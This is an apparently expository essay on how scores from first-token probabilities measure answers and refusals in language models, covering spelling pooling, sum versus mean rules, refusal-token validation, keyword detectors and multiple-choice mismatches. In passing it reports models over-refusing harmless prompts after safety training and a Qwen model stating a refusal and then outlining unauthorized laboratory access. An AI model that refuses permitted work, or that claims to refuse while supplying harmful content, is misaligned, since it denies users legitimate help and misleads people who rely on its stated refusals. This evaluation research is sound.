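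Switching to letters had much larger effects. It lowered SmolVLM-256M's score on POPE by 20.2 points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 27.6), leaving it close to the 50% expected from random guessing. When asked about a couch that wasn't there, this model gave "yes" a probability of 0.001 in the bare reading and 0.88 in the typed one, and it wrote "No." In an earlier run, reversing the options changed its answer on 401 of the 500 questions, so it was mostly following the letter or its position. Qwen's score rose by 1.8 points with letters, which could be chance.

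Qwen came first on both tests under all four readings, but its lead over TinyLLaVA on POPE ranged from 2.8 to 36.2 points. The order of SmolVLM-500M and TinyLLaVA depended on the reading, although SmolVLM-500M ran with different image processing and numerical precision on POPE. The order below Qwen also changed on ChartQA, but 104 questions are too few to separate most of these scores.

Comparing only accuracies can make two readings look almost equivalent even when they disagree on many questions. Between the bare and typed readings, SmolVLM-500M went from wrong to right on 40 of 104 ChartQA questions and from right to wrong on 39, so 79 results changed for a net gain of one. The paper's main table implies a gain of two, which doesn't fit those counts.

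Calibration error on POPE also changed, rising from 22.1 points in the bare reading to 40.9 in the typed reading for SmolVLM-256M, while falling from 6.5 to 5.0 for Qwen.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the prompt wording and the token forms together. SmolVLM-256M's accuracy rose by 13.2 points in one combination and fell by 10.2 in another, while TinyLLaVA's fell by 17.2. Qwen's changes stayed between −0.4 and +2.0 points. Adding wrong answer words, in pools of up to 50, changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Under a maximum rule, an extra word matters only if its logit is higher than those of both yes and no.

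Some of the variation is unrelated to tokens. With the bare reading, SmolVLM-256M scored 71.8% in the main run and 64.0% in the run that tested extra words. The cause is probably image processing, since changing the hardware and numerical precision altered none of the answers in a check on 64 questions.

Qwen, the largest of the four models, was also the steadiest, but all four are small. Size doesn't guarantee steadiness, since the 11.7-point gap on HellaSwag came from a model with 72 billion parameters.

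### Pooling the spellings

Two recent studies pool the spellings of each answer, with different rules for which to include. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines how the rest of a model responds when researchers disable one part of it. Its prompts ask whether a statement is true or false. The score counts "true", "True", " true", " True" and " TRUE" on one side and the same five spellings of "false" on the other, leaving out any that the tokenizer splits into multiple tokens.

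The other study uses a general rule instead of a fixed list. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, that differed in expected return and risk. For the seven open models, they summed the probabilities of all tokens that matched each letter, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

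By that rule, the English article "a" counts as choosing portfolio A. This matches the published token numbers, which include seven for A in Llama 3.1, among them 32 ("A"), 362 (" A"), 64 ("a") and 264 (" a"). B also has lower-case forms, but "b" isn't an ordinary word, so any error from this rule favours A.

The prompt limits this problem by ending with "I choose Option", after which an article is unlikely. The problem would be bigger at the start of an unrestricted reply, where "A" could begin a sentence such as "A balanced portfolio would suit you".

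Buchanan and Foster also presented each pair of portfolios twice, with the letters swapped, and took half the difference between the two results. This removes a constant advantage for A, but the article's contribution need not be constant. Let $r$ be the article's probability divided by the probability of a genuine A, and let $r'$ be the same ratio after the swap. Pooling the two raises A's log-probability by $\log(1+r)$, so the error left in the corrected score is

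$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log(1+r) - \log(1+r')\big]$$

Suppose the article has a probability of 0.001 in both presentations. If a genuine A has a probability of 0.90 in one and 0.05 in the other, the error is about −0.01, which is negligible. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.0001, the error is about −1.2. The score understates strong preferences because the measured probability of A cannot fall below that of the article. This could matter for Gemma 4, whose less favoured letter can easily reach such low probabilities, since the gap between its letters grows by about 1.5 for each extra percentage point of return, other things equal.

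The most direct evidence is a footnote in which Buchanan and Foster report that replacing A and B with randomly selected tokens made no meaningful difference to the results, though they give no figures. The answer labels receive more than 99.9% of the probability in several models, but this can't settle the question because it includes any probability on "A" as an article.

One of their tests, which has no correction for swapped letters, offers the same portfolio as both A and B and checks whether the letters get equal probability. Most of the open models favoured A, as they would if the English article "A" added to that letter's probability. But Qwen 3 14B's average score corresponds to one letter being about 2,000 times as likely as the other, far more than the article could explain.

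The main finding, that every model was averse to risk, therefore seems reliable. It also holds for five proprietary models, for which Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion from sampled choices. The exact strength of a preference is less certain, but the prompt's wording probably affects it much more than the article "a" does. For Llama 3.1 8B, a more compact prompt cut the estimated risk aversion from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Anyone using a similar rule can check it without extra computation by printing how much of A's probability comes from " a".

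### Sum, maximum or mean

Once the tokens are fixed, their values have to become one number per side. With $z_t$ as the logit of token $t$ and $S$ as the tokens on one side, the usual choices are

$$\text{sum: } \log \sum_{t \in S} e^{z_t} \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_{t \in S} z_t \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} z_t$$

The score is the value for one side minus the value for the other. To combine the spelling variants on each side into one value, Buchanan and Foster take the sum, Zeng and colleagues take the maximum, and Ahmad and colleagues take the mean.

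The score is the same whether it uses mean logits or mean log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels as it does in a simple logit difference. Ahmad and colleagues use raw logits so that their measurements won't depend on the rest of the vocabulary. That is a good reason to avoid probabilities, but a difference in mean log-probability would have worked equally well.

The other choices can give very different results. Suppose a model gives two positive words a probability of 0.10 each and the only negative word 0.15. The researcher then adds a second negative word with a probability of 0.000001.

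| Rule | One negative word | Two negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Maximum | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Mean logit or mean log-probability | −0.41 | +5.55 |

As with "Regrettably" in the refusal example, one rare word lowers the average for its own list, here from −1.9 to −7.9, which makes the model look far more positive. A score of +5.55 means that the geometric mean probability of the positive words is about 260 times that of the negative words. This describes the two lists correctly but gives little information about what the model will write.

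The sum and the maximum are stable here but have opposite signs. The next word is more likely to be positive than negative (0.20 to 0.15), but the single most likely word is negative. This can also happen with spellings. If three spellings of "yes" have 0.15 each and "No" has 0.25, the maximum is higher for no, although yes has 0.45 in total. The disagreement has a limit, because the sum on each side is at most its largest term times the number of tokens. With four spellings on each side, the two scores differ by at most log 4, or about 1.39.

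When an answer has several spellings, it is natural to sum their probabilities. The model can write only one of them at a given position, so the sum is the probability of the answer. If synonyms are included, the lists for both answers again need to be equally thorough.

A mean over spellings is safer when the two lists match, as they do in the study by Ahmad and colleagues. " TRUE" and " FALSE" are both rare, so they lower both means. The lists no longer match if a tokenizer keeps one spelling of a pair as a single token and splits the other. Ahmad and colleagues chose the mean partly because it keeps the scale comparable when the lists differ in length, but it doesn't restore the balance between rare and common spellings. Dropping both spellings of a pair whenever either one splits would restore that balance.

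Like a simple logit difference, none of these scores measures probability outside the chosen tokens. Rescaling the chosen tokens' probabilities to add up to one doesn't help, since the positive share is 57% whether the two sums are 0.20 and 0.15 or 0.0020 and 0.0015. Zeng and colleagues compute confidence this way, using only the scores for yes and no. In the portfolio task, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that stood for neither A nor B, which the gap between the two letters does not reflect.

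### What subtracting a baseline cancels

Many studies report how much a score changes from a baseline, such as a neutral prompt or the unaltered model. When the score is a mean of log-probabilities, subtracting the baseline cancels each word's general rarity, as it did in Venkatesh's mood score. Take the four words from the table and suppose that in the baseline the positive words have a probability of 0.05 each, while the negative ones again have 0.15 and 0.000001. The mean score rises from +4.86 in the baseline to +5.55, a change of +0.69 that the rare word does not affect. The sum also changes by +0.69, the logarithm of 2, because the probabilities of both positive words have doubled.

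Subtracting a baseline corrects for the rare word's low starting probability, but the word still counts as much as a common one in the mean. The correction therefore works only as long as the rare word's probability stays the same. Suppose it rises from 0.000001 to 0.00001 while the probabilities of the positive words double as before. The sum still changes by +0.69, but the mean now changes by −0.46. The mean score becomes more negative even though the positive words have gained 0.10 of the model's probability and the rare negative word only 0.000009.

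Subtracting the baseline also does not recover probability that moves to unlisted synonyms, and it can introduce new effects. For example, a neutral message about a delivery may make "received" more likely, and the subtraction then carries that effect into the score for the news with its sign reversed.

### Choosing a score for 900 nouns

Punzo and colleagues are among the few to compare scoring rules before choosing one. They gave four models pairs of openings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should continue with a thing. They needed a score to guide their search for the model's circuit, meaning the parts and connections responsible for this distinction.

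They tried three candidate scores. The first was the mean logit of all the person nouns minus that of all the thing nouns. The second averaged only the highest-scoring nouns on each side, in case hundreds of irrelevant words diluted the signal. The third was the difference in mean probability. They plotted how well each score separated the two kinds of opening, and chose the first because it used the complete lists and was stable across models. The probabilities fell within too small a range, which is unavoidable with long lists because the mean probability of 450 nouns can't exceed 1/450, or about 0.002.

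Long lists also reduce the rare-word problem. When one noun out of 450 becomes ten times as likely, the mean logit for its side moves by about 0.005, compared with 1.15 in a list of two. But the score then mostly reflects words that are implausible in context. After "The ship was maneuvered by the", "captain" is a plausible next word and "lawyer" is not, but they count equally. This suited Punzo and colleagues, who were interested in people in general, but it would be a poor way to predict the next word.

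Punzo and colleagues counted a pair as a success if the first opening scored above zero and the second below. Between 45% and 50% of the 9,532 pairs passed, depending on the model, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But zero has no special meaning for a difference of mean logits. If a model gives thing nouns higher logits whatever the sentence, both scores shift downwards, and a pair can fail even though the model responds to the verb in the right direction. Subtracting one opening's score from the other's would cancel the shift. They computed that difference too, but looked for a circuit only in pairs that had passed the sign test, so the choice of score also determined which sentences they studied.

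Their comparison covers how the scores separate sentences, but not whether the other two scores would have led to the same circuit. Changing the target words did affect the circuit. When the researchers replaced the common nouns with names, dropped the final "the" from each opening and repeated the search, the old and new circuits shared only about 40% to 70% of their combined connections.

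## Testing refusal tokens against written answers

A score may not track refusal even if the tokens are chosen carefully and the arithmetic is correct. To check, a researcher has to let the model write its replies, label which ones are refusals, and compare those labels with the score.

### The refusal metric

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced the refusal metric, a common starting point, as a substitute for generating replies because it takes less compute. The metric is the log-odds that the first token of the reply belongs to a set of refusal tokens. The researchers chose the set separately for each family of models, based on how its refusals usually begin. For four of the five families, the set contains only the token "I".

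| Model family | Refusal tokens | Typical openings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | "I", "As" | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Gemma | "I" | "I cannot" |
| Yi | "I" | "I'm sorry" |
| Llama 2 Chat | "I" | "I cannot" |
| Llama 3 Instruct | "I" | "I cannot" |

The researchers used the metric to filter their prompts, dropping harmful instructions that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above zero. They also used the average score to compare interventions (changes to a model's internal states) on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They describe full replies as the most accurate way to judge refusal, and their main results rely on full replies.

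The paper's evidence for the metric is that harmful and harmless instructions get clearly different scores in a small Gemma model. But models don't refuse every harmful instruction. Among the labelled replies in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones. A score that separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly would therefore wrongly predict refusal for more than a third of the harmful ones. The same caution applies to the average probability of 0.95 that Burdisso and colleagues found for "I" on harmful requests.

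Filtering prompts by the metric can also hide its errors. If a model refuses a harmful instruction with "Unfortunately", the score may fall below zero, and the filter removes that instruction. Every harmful instruction that remains scores as a refusal, so the filtered set can't show how many refusals the metric misses.

*Do Stop Me Now* (2025), a paper on detecting stock replies early, objects that someone has to list the refusal tokens by hand. As an alternative, it describes training a model to begin its refusals with a special token and then reading that token's probability. This avoids guessing which words signal a refusal, but it requires retraining, so it can't measure a model as it stands.

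### Checking a token against labelled replies

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) checked their refusal tokens on tens of thousands of replies before using the tokens to study how multiple-choice formats affect refusal. They removed the answer options from all 3,668 questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B replied to each question ten times and Qwen3 8B eight times. The researchers then labelled each reply as a refusal or non-refusal by searching for refusal phrases, and counted how the replies in each group began.

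| Model | Token | Refusals that open with it | Other replies that open with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I" | 99.5% of 3,713 | 1.7% of 32,967 |
| Qwen3 8B | "I" or "As" | 94.4% of 375 | 0.8% of 28,969 |

A test's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of refusals it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of other replies it wrongly flags as refusals, and its specificity is one minus that rate. Both models do well on sensitivity and specificity.

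The test's precision is the share of replies beginning with a refusal token that are actually refusals. For Llama, "I" opens about 3,694 refusals and 560 other replies, so the precision is 3,694 out of 4,254, or 87%. For Qwen, "I" or "As" opens about 354 refusals and 232 other replies, so the precision is only 60%.

Qwen's false-positive rate is half of Llama's, and yet four in ten of its flagged replies are not refusals. The reason is that Qwen seldom refuses. Only 1.3% of its replies were refusals, compared with 10.1% of Llama's, so even a tiny error rate among its many other replies produces a lot of false alarms. With $r$ as the true refusal rate, Se as sensitivity and Sp as specificity,

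$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{Se}\, r}{\mathrm{Se}\, r + (1 - \mathrm{Sp})(1 - r)}$$

If Qwen refused as often as Llama and the tokens kept the same error rates, their precision would be 93%.

The false alarms also inflate the measured refusal rate. Counting openings would put Qwen's rate at 2.0% instead of 1.3%, and Llama's at 11.6% instead of 10.1%.

These figures depend on labels that are partly circular. Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", which start with "I". A reply such as "Unfortunately, that information is restricted" might contain none of the phrases, and would then count as an ordinary answer that correctly doesn't begin with "I" instead of a missed refusal. The sensitivity of 99.5% may therefore be too high. The precision could be too low, because some of the 560 supposed false alarms may be refusals that use unlisted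 phrases. Labels from people who had read the replies would show whether either figure is wrong.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of prompt either. Llama's ordinary answers most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%), as one would expect with factual questions. If the prompts asked for advice or for help with a letter, more answers would begin with "I'd be happy to", and the false-positive rate would rise.

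### A common opening with a weak score

The "I can't" score in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses an opening that is more specific than "I" and begins about 88% of the model's refusals. But it ranked a refusal above a non-refusal only 76% of the time.

That figure, more exactly 0.764, is the score's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. Ties count half:

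$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{refusal}} > s_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{refusal}} = s_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose three refusals score −1, −2 and −9, and two other replies score −4 and −12. The refusal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a refusal and another reply, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The refusal rate doesn't affect the AUROC.

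The 12% of refusals that begin in other ways can't account for all of the low AUROC. Even if they all scored below every answered prompt, the AUROC would be 0.88 as long as every "I can't" refusal scored above every answered prompt. The actual AUROC was lower, so if the validation sample had a similar mix of openings, some prompts that led to "I can't" must have scored below prompts that the model answered.

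The scale of the scores suggests another problem. The study fits a regression that predicts the score from features of the model's internal state, and the best cut-offs on those predictions were between about −26 and −28. The paper attributes this to log-probabilities being low even for prompts the model refuses. But a log-probability of −28 corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. A model would almost never write an opening that unlikely, let alone begin most of its refusals with it. The scoring prompts may have differed slightly from the prompts that produced the replies, for instance in their chat formatting. The regression's predictions may also be on a different scale from the scores.

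A simple check for this kind of mismatch is to compare the average probability of an opening with how often the model writes it. The two should match, apart from chance, when the model samples directly from its next-token probabilities. If the average is 0.001 but the opening begins a quarter of all replies, the score is measuring the wrong thing.

For a test with only two outcomes, such as whether a reply begins with "I", the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the WMDP replies, it is 0.99 for Llama and 0.97 for Qwen. These tests were easier than predicting a reply from a probability, because they used the first token of the same reply that was labeled. Qwen's tokens also show that a test can have an AUROC of 0.97 and a precision of 60%.

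### Adding up whole phrases

The main reason to score phrases instead of single tokens is that a phrase such as "I can't" rules out "I'd be glad to". The "I can't" score adds up two versions of the phrase with different apostrophes, because they are different token sequences.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a much longer list to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless prompts. With $\mathcal{S}$ as the list, $x$ as the prompt and $y_t$ as the $t$-th token of a phrase $y$, their score is

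$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum equals the probability that a reply opens with a listed phrase only if no phrase is the beginning of another. The list used by Lu and colleagues includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". Every reply that opens with the longer phrase also opens with the shorter one, so the sum counts it twice. The sum can therefore exceed one. If "I cannot" has a probability of 0.80 and "I cannot fulfill" has a probability of 0.60, the sum is 1.40, although the probability that a reply opens with either phrase is 0.80.

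The remedy is to drop the longer phrase, provided that the shorter one is still specific to refusals. For example, "I can" is the beginning of "I can't", but it doesn't belong on a list of refusals because it isn't specific to them.

Lu and colleagues tracked this score while training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The refusal probability for an ordinary prompt about what happens when a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. Double counting can only raise the total, so the true probability of the listed openings may have been lower. More importantly, the scores for a harmful prompt and a harmless one that looked harmful rose and fell together. Double counting affects this comparison less because both prompts were scored with the same list, but each curve shows only one prompt. They also found that actual refusal rates for the two kinds of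 prompt rose together, which is better evidence.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a way to build a phrase list that avoids overlaps. They wanted to detect the start of a refusal before switching a model to more random sampling. For each model, they generated 11 replies to each of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts and labeled the replies with a classifier called WildGuard. They looked for common openings among the refusals that an existing list had missed. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the replies that began with it were refusals, and dropped longer phrases when a shorter one covered the same cases.

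The number of new phrases ranged from 2 for Qwen2.5 to 20 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Even so, the method missed 715 of 8,512 refusals in the main evaluation. Most of the missed replies deflected the request, pushed back on it or used wording that wasn't on the list. The miss rate was 2.5% for Llama 3.1 and 20% for Qwen2.5, so the same procedure can be much less sensitive for one model than for another.

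The 98% requirement also depends on the calibration prompts, half of which were harmful. On ordinary requests, where refusals are rarer, the same phrases would have lower precision, as "I" and "As" did for Qwen3.

### Errors that change with the experiment

A test with a constant error can still show whether refusal went up or down. An experiment that changes how the model words its refusals is a greater danger, because it also changes the test's sensitivity.

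Suppose a researcher instructs a chatbot to be warmer. The chatbot refuses as often as before, but many refusals that used to begin with "I cannot help with that" now begin with "That sounds stressful".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Measured refusal rate | 48.5% | 31% |

The researcher would report that refusals had fallen by 17.5 percentage points, when only the wording had changed. An average of log-odds could mislead even more. If the probability of "I" drops from 0.95 to 0.10 on a prompt the model still refuses, the refusal metric falls from +2.94 to −2.20.

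The measured rate $m$ combines the refusals that the test catches with the other replies that it wrongly flags:

$$m = \mathrm{Se}\, r + (1 - \mathrm{Sp})(1 - r)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$r = \frac{m + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.485 − 0.02) / 0.93 = 0.50 before the change and (0.31 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 0.50 after it.

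The correction works only if the researcher measures the error rates separately for each condition, using labelled replies from that condition. If they measured sensitivity only before the change and applied that figure to both conditions, the corrected rate after the change would still be 31%.

Those replies must include some that the test did not flag. Checking only the flagged replies gives the precision but doesn't show how many refusals the test missed. With a random sample from each group, there is also a more direct estimate of the true rate:

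$$r = m \times (\text{refusals among flagged}) + (1 - m) \times (\text{refusals among unflagged})$$

After the change in the example, 96.8% of the flagged replies and 29.0% of the unflagged ones are refusals, which again gives 50%.

The correction adds uncertainty. If the researcher estimates the sensitivity of 60% from 100 labelled refusals, that estimate alone gives the corrected rate a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

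Low refusal rates are especially hard to correct. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, compared a refusal classifier with human labels on 2,250 replies and found a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 94.2%. With these error rates, a measured refusal rate of 50% corrects to 49%, but a measured 10% corrects to 4.7%. A measured 5% corrects to an impossible −0.9%, because the classifier should label 5.8% of replies as refusals even if none are. A negative result can come from chance or from error rates that don't apply to the new replies.

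In that study, Zhang and colleagues added words such as "poetic" or "whimsical" to the end of prompts, and the model often carried out the request in that style. Ten such words lowered refusal by an average of 18.6 points on harmful prompts and 30.0 points on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. The added words could also change how refusals were worded. A refusal in verse might not begin with "I", so a token score could have exaggerated the drop. They instead used a language model to check the whole reply for an explicit refusal. Two other judges almost always agreed with it, but that comparison covered replies from only one of their eight models.

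In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) measured how much the sensitivity of refusal detection varied between versions of a model. They had trained these versions to behave consistently when the same prompt is split into unusual tokens. To detect refusals, they searched the first 200 characters of each reply for a fixed list of phrases. On prompts with eight altered characters, this search missed between 7.0% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the version. It missed the largest share in the version with the lowest reported refusal rate.

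At those extremes, two versions that both refused 60% of the time would appear to refuse 55.8% and 41.7% of the time, assuming no false positives. Part of the reported differences therefore comes from the detector. Wolf and colleagues rely on the order of the versions instead of the size of the gaps, but the order can also be wrong. In the worst case, one version's reported rate must be at least 34% higher than another's, in relative terms, to guarantee that it refuses more often.

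There is little evidence on false positives. All five flagged replies in a hand-labelled sample were refusals, but a detector with a precision of only 55% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

Error rates can still change when a classifier reads the whole reply. Wolf and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge whether attacks on the models had succeeded. It labelled 73% of degenerate replies (such as a single repeated token) as unsafe, compared with 16% of other replies. Some training methods produced far more degenerate replies than others. For one version of Gemma 3 4B, excluding them lowered an attack's measured success rate from 64.0% to 24.5%.

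### Keyword lists on full replies

Researchers often use keyword lists to label written replies, so the lists' errors can end up in the labels used to test a token score. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used 12 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of them, regardless of capitalization.

The paper gives examples of two kinds of failure, all from models that the researchers had altered. Some replies contain no listed phrase but don't do what the user asked. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a Llama model replied that it was happy to help and then explained how we know the Earth is round. Other replies contain a listed phrase but still give the user what they asked for. A Qwen model said that it could not provide scripts for illegal activities, then outlined how to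 gain unauthorized access to a laboratory.

To catch such cases, the researchers also used a safety classifier to check whether each reply was harmful. A reply that contains both a refusal phrase and harmful content is probably not a real refusal. A reply with neither may be a correction, a deflection or a useless attempt at an answer.

Searching for refusal phrases only at the start of a reply reduces false positives but misses refusals that come later. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias evaluations, reports a hand check of 67 flagged replies in one dataset, of which 63 were refusals. All 54 replies that began with a listed phrase were refusals. In the other 13, the phrase came later, and four of these were substantial answers that happened to contain it. Searching only the start would have removed all four false positives but missed nine refusals.

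Overall precision was 94%, but it also differed between models. All 63 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged reply each, and neither was a refusal.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which studies how personas in prompts affect refusal, looks for refusal phrases only at the beginning of each reply. Its list includes "No," and "No.", and one of its tasks is about whether a text is offensive. Depending on how the prompt words the question, "No, it isn't offensive" could be a valid answer rather than a refusal.

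Keywords can work well when they suit the task. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), a study of questions that have no valid answer, reports only four false positives in an audit of 4,500 outputs, three of them from a single pairing of model and topic. The study nevertheless switched to a rubric that a language model helps to apply.

*RULE* (2025) reports that its patterns agreed with human labels in more than 95% of sampled cases. The patterns classify "I'm not sure about that" as a refusal, which makes sense in a study that trains models to forget information, because admitting ignorance is the goal. In a safety test, the same sentence would more likely be an honest expression of uncertainty.

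Even safety researchers define refusal in different ways. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if it then does so. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* instructed its judge to count a reply as compliance if the model first refuses but then complies, and as refusal if the model corrects a harmful premise.

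| Reply | 12-phrase list | Zhang and colleagues | *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a refusal, then complies | Refusal | Refusal | Compliance |
| Corrects a harmful premise without a refusal phrase | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Refusal |

The judge in the last column saw only the first 30 tokens of each reply, so it could not detect whether a model changed course later. A first-token score is even more limited in this way. It is better suited to predicting whether a model will state a refusal than whether it will withhold the content.

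People also disagree about individual replies. Three of the authors on Howard and colleagues' paper labeled 50 replies, and each pair agreed on 82% to 90% of them. The paper's main labels came from a majority vote of three classifiers and matched the human majority on 45 replies. The classifiers' vote labeled the other five as refusals, but most of the annotators did not. In two of these five, the model declined requests for the medical records of Sherlock Holmes and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. The annotators' guidelines didn't count saying that a request is impossible as a refusal, but one of the three still labeled each of these two replies a refusal.

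## When the first token and the written answer disagree

Multiple-choice questions can cause trouble just as refusal words can, even though the researcher only has to compare a few letters. A chatbot may open its reply with "Sure", an apology or some reasoning instead of a letter, but the score is still based only on the letters.

Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 95% of the time, and the letters A to D have first-token probabilities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.004 and 0.001. The first-token reading gives C, and if the researcher rescales the four probabilities to add up to one, C gets 57%. But the model then writes "Sure! The answer is A."

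The probability that a reply ends up choosing option $k$ is a sum over every possible opening token $o$:

$$P(k) = \sum_{o} P(o)\,P(k \mid o)$$

The first-token reading reflects only replies that begin with an option letter. In the example, these make up 0.7% of replies, and the other 99.3% could favour any option.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem misalignment. It distinguishes misalignment from misinterpretation, where the reply opens with a valid letter but uses it as an ordinary word, like the article "A" in the portfolio study. High coverage rules out most misalignment but not misinterpretation.

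### Six models and 414 opinion questions

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first token and the written answer differ. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, originally from the Pew Research Center. The six models were chat versions of Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They asked each model every question ten times with the options in different orders, which evens out any preference for particular letters.

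The researchers also tried four versions of the instruction. The weakest told the model to select one of the options. One stronger version told it to give only a single letter, and another told it to start its answer with one. The fourth added a sample question that ended with "Answer: C".

To classify the written replies, the researchers labelled 2,070 by hand and trained a language model on most of them. The model correctly classified 99% of the remaining labelled replies, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

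The first token and the written answer disagreed on 66.2% of the opinion questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. They generally disagreed less often for the Mistral models than for the Llama models.

Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but a considerable part had other causes. The smallest Llama model refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, although Santurkar and colleagues, who assembled the questions in 2023, reported few refusals. Their first-token method left out the "Refused" option. Wang and colleagues restored it, but the method still misses a refusal that opens with an apology, because the apology doesn't begin with the option's letter.

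When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token reading was C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama model, compared with 32.1% when the prompt instructed the model to start with a letter. The order of the options varied, so the model's opinions could not explain this preference for C. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the letters. When the researchers changed the sample to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token readings and the written answers shifted towards A and B. They advise against using sample answers in opinion surveys, where there is no correct answer to demonstrate.

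On MMLU, the smallest Llama model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. The two readings differed on 51.4% of the questions, so the 6.1-point gap in accuracy understates how often they disagreed, as with the yes/no readings on ChartQA. For the newer Mistral 7B, the accuracies were 0.4 points apart, but the readings differed on 10.2% of questions.

### Written answers are usually steadier

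Disagreement alone doesn't show which reading is better. In the companion paper *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested which one stays more consistent when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as typos, swapped words and reordered options. They instructed all four models to give only a single letter.

The last two columns of the table show how much the answers varied, measured as entropy, when the order of the options changed. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between two options.

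| Model | Mismatch on MMLU | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2 | 53.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2 | 47.6 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9 | 43.1 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2 | 50.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The written answers varied less than the first-token answers for every model except Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer. The researchers also tried PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the first-token scores. For the two models whose first token and written answer disagreed more than half the time, the written answers still showed less bias towards particular letters than the corrected scores.

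Refusals explain only part of this steadiness. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, so its written answers there were perfectly consistent and showed no letter bias. But Gemma's written answers were also much steadier than its first tokens, even though it rarely gave an answer outside the listed options.

First-token scoring can also produce an accuracy for questions the model never answered, as it did for 895 questions in the moral scenarios.

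Some of the mismatch arose because some models don't put the answer letter first. Llama 2 begins its replies with a bare space token, and Gemma usually begins with "Answer:", so the letter comes second or third. Reading the letters at those later positions made the scores slightly steadier, but they were still less steady than the written answers.

In another test, the researchers added three options: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". This changed the first-token choice on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama and Gemma models, much more often than it changed the written answer. For Mistral, both changed on about a quarter of questions.

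The written score isn't exact either. The two papers report the same first-token accuracy for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, 34.9%, but different written accuracies, 41.0% and 43.1%. The difference must come from the replies or from how the classifier labeled them.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Later studies found that some newer models almost always begin their replies with a letter, while others hardly ever do. Cappelletti and colleagues checked how often a model's most probable first token was a valid letter when the model wasn't told to reply with only a letter. They then repeated the test with the reply already started for the model: "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The accuracies in the table come from ranking the letters, and all figures are percentages on MMLU.

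| Model | First token is a letter | Accuracy | First token is a letter, with opening | Accuracy, with opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 63.1 | 99.3 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9 | 68.9 | 97.0 | 69.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 66.0 |
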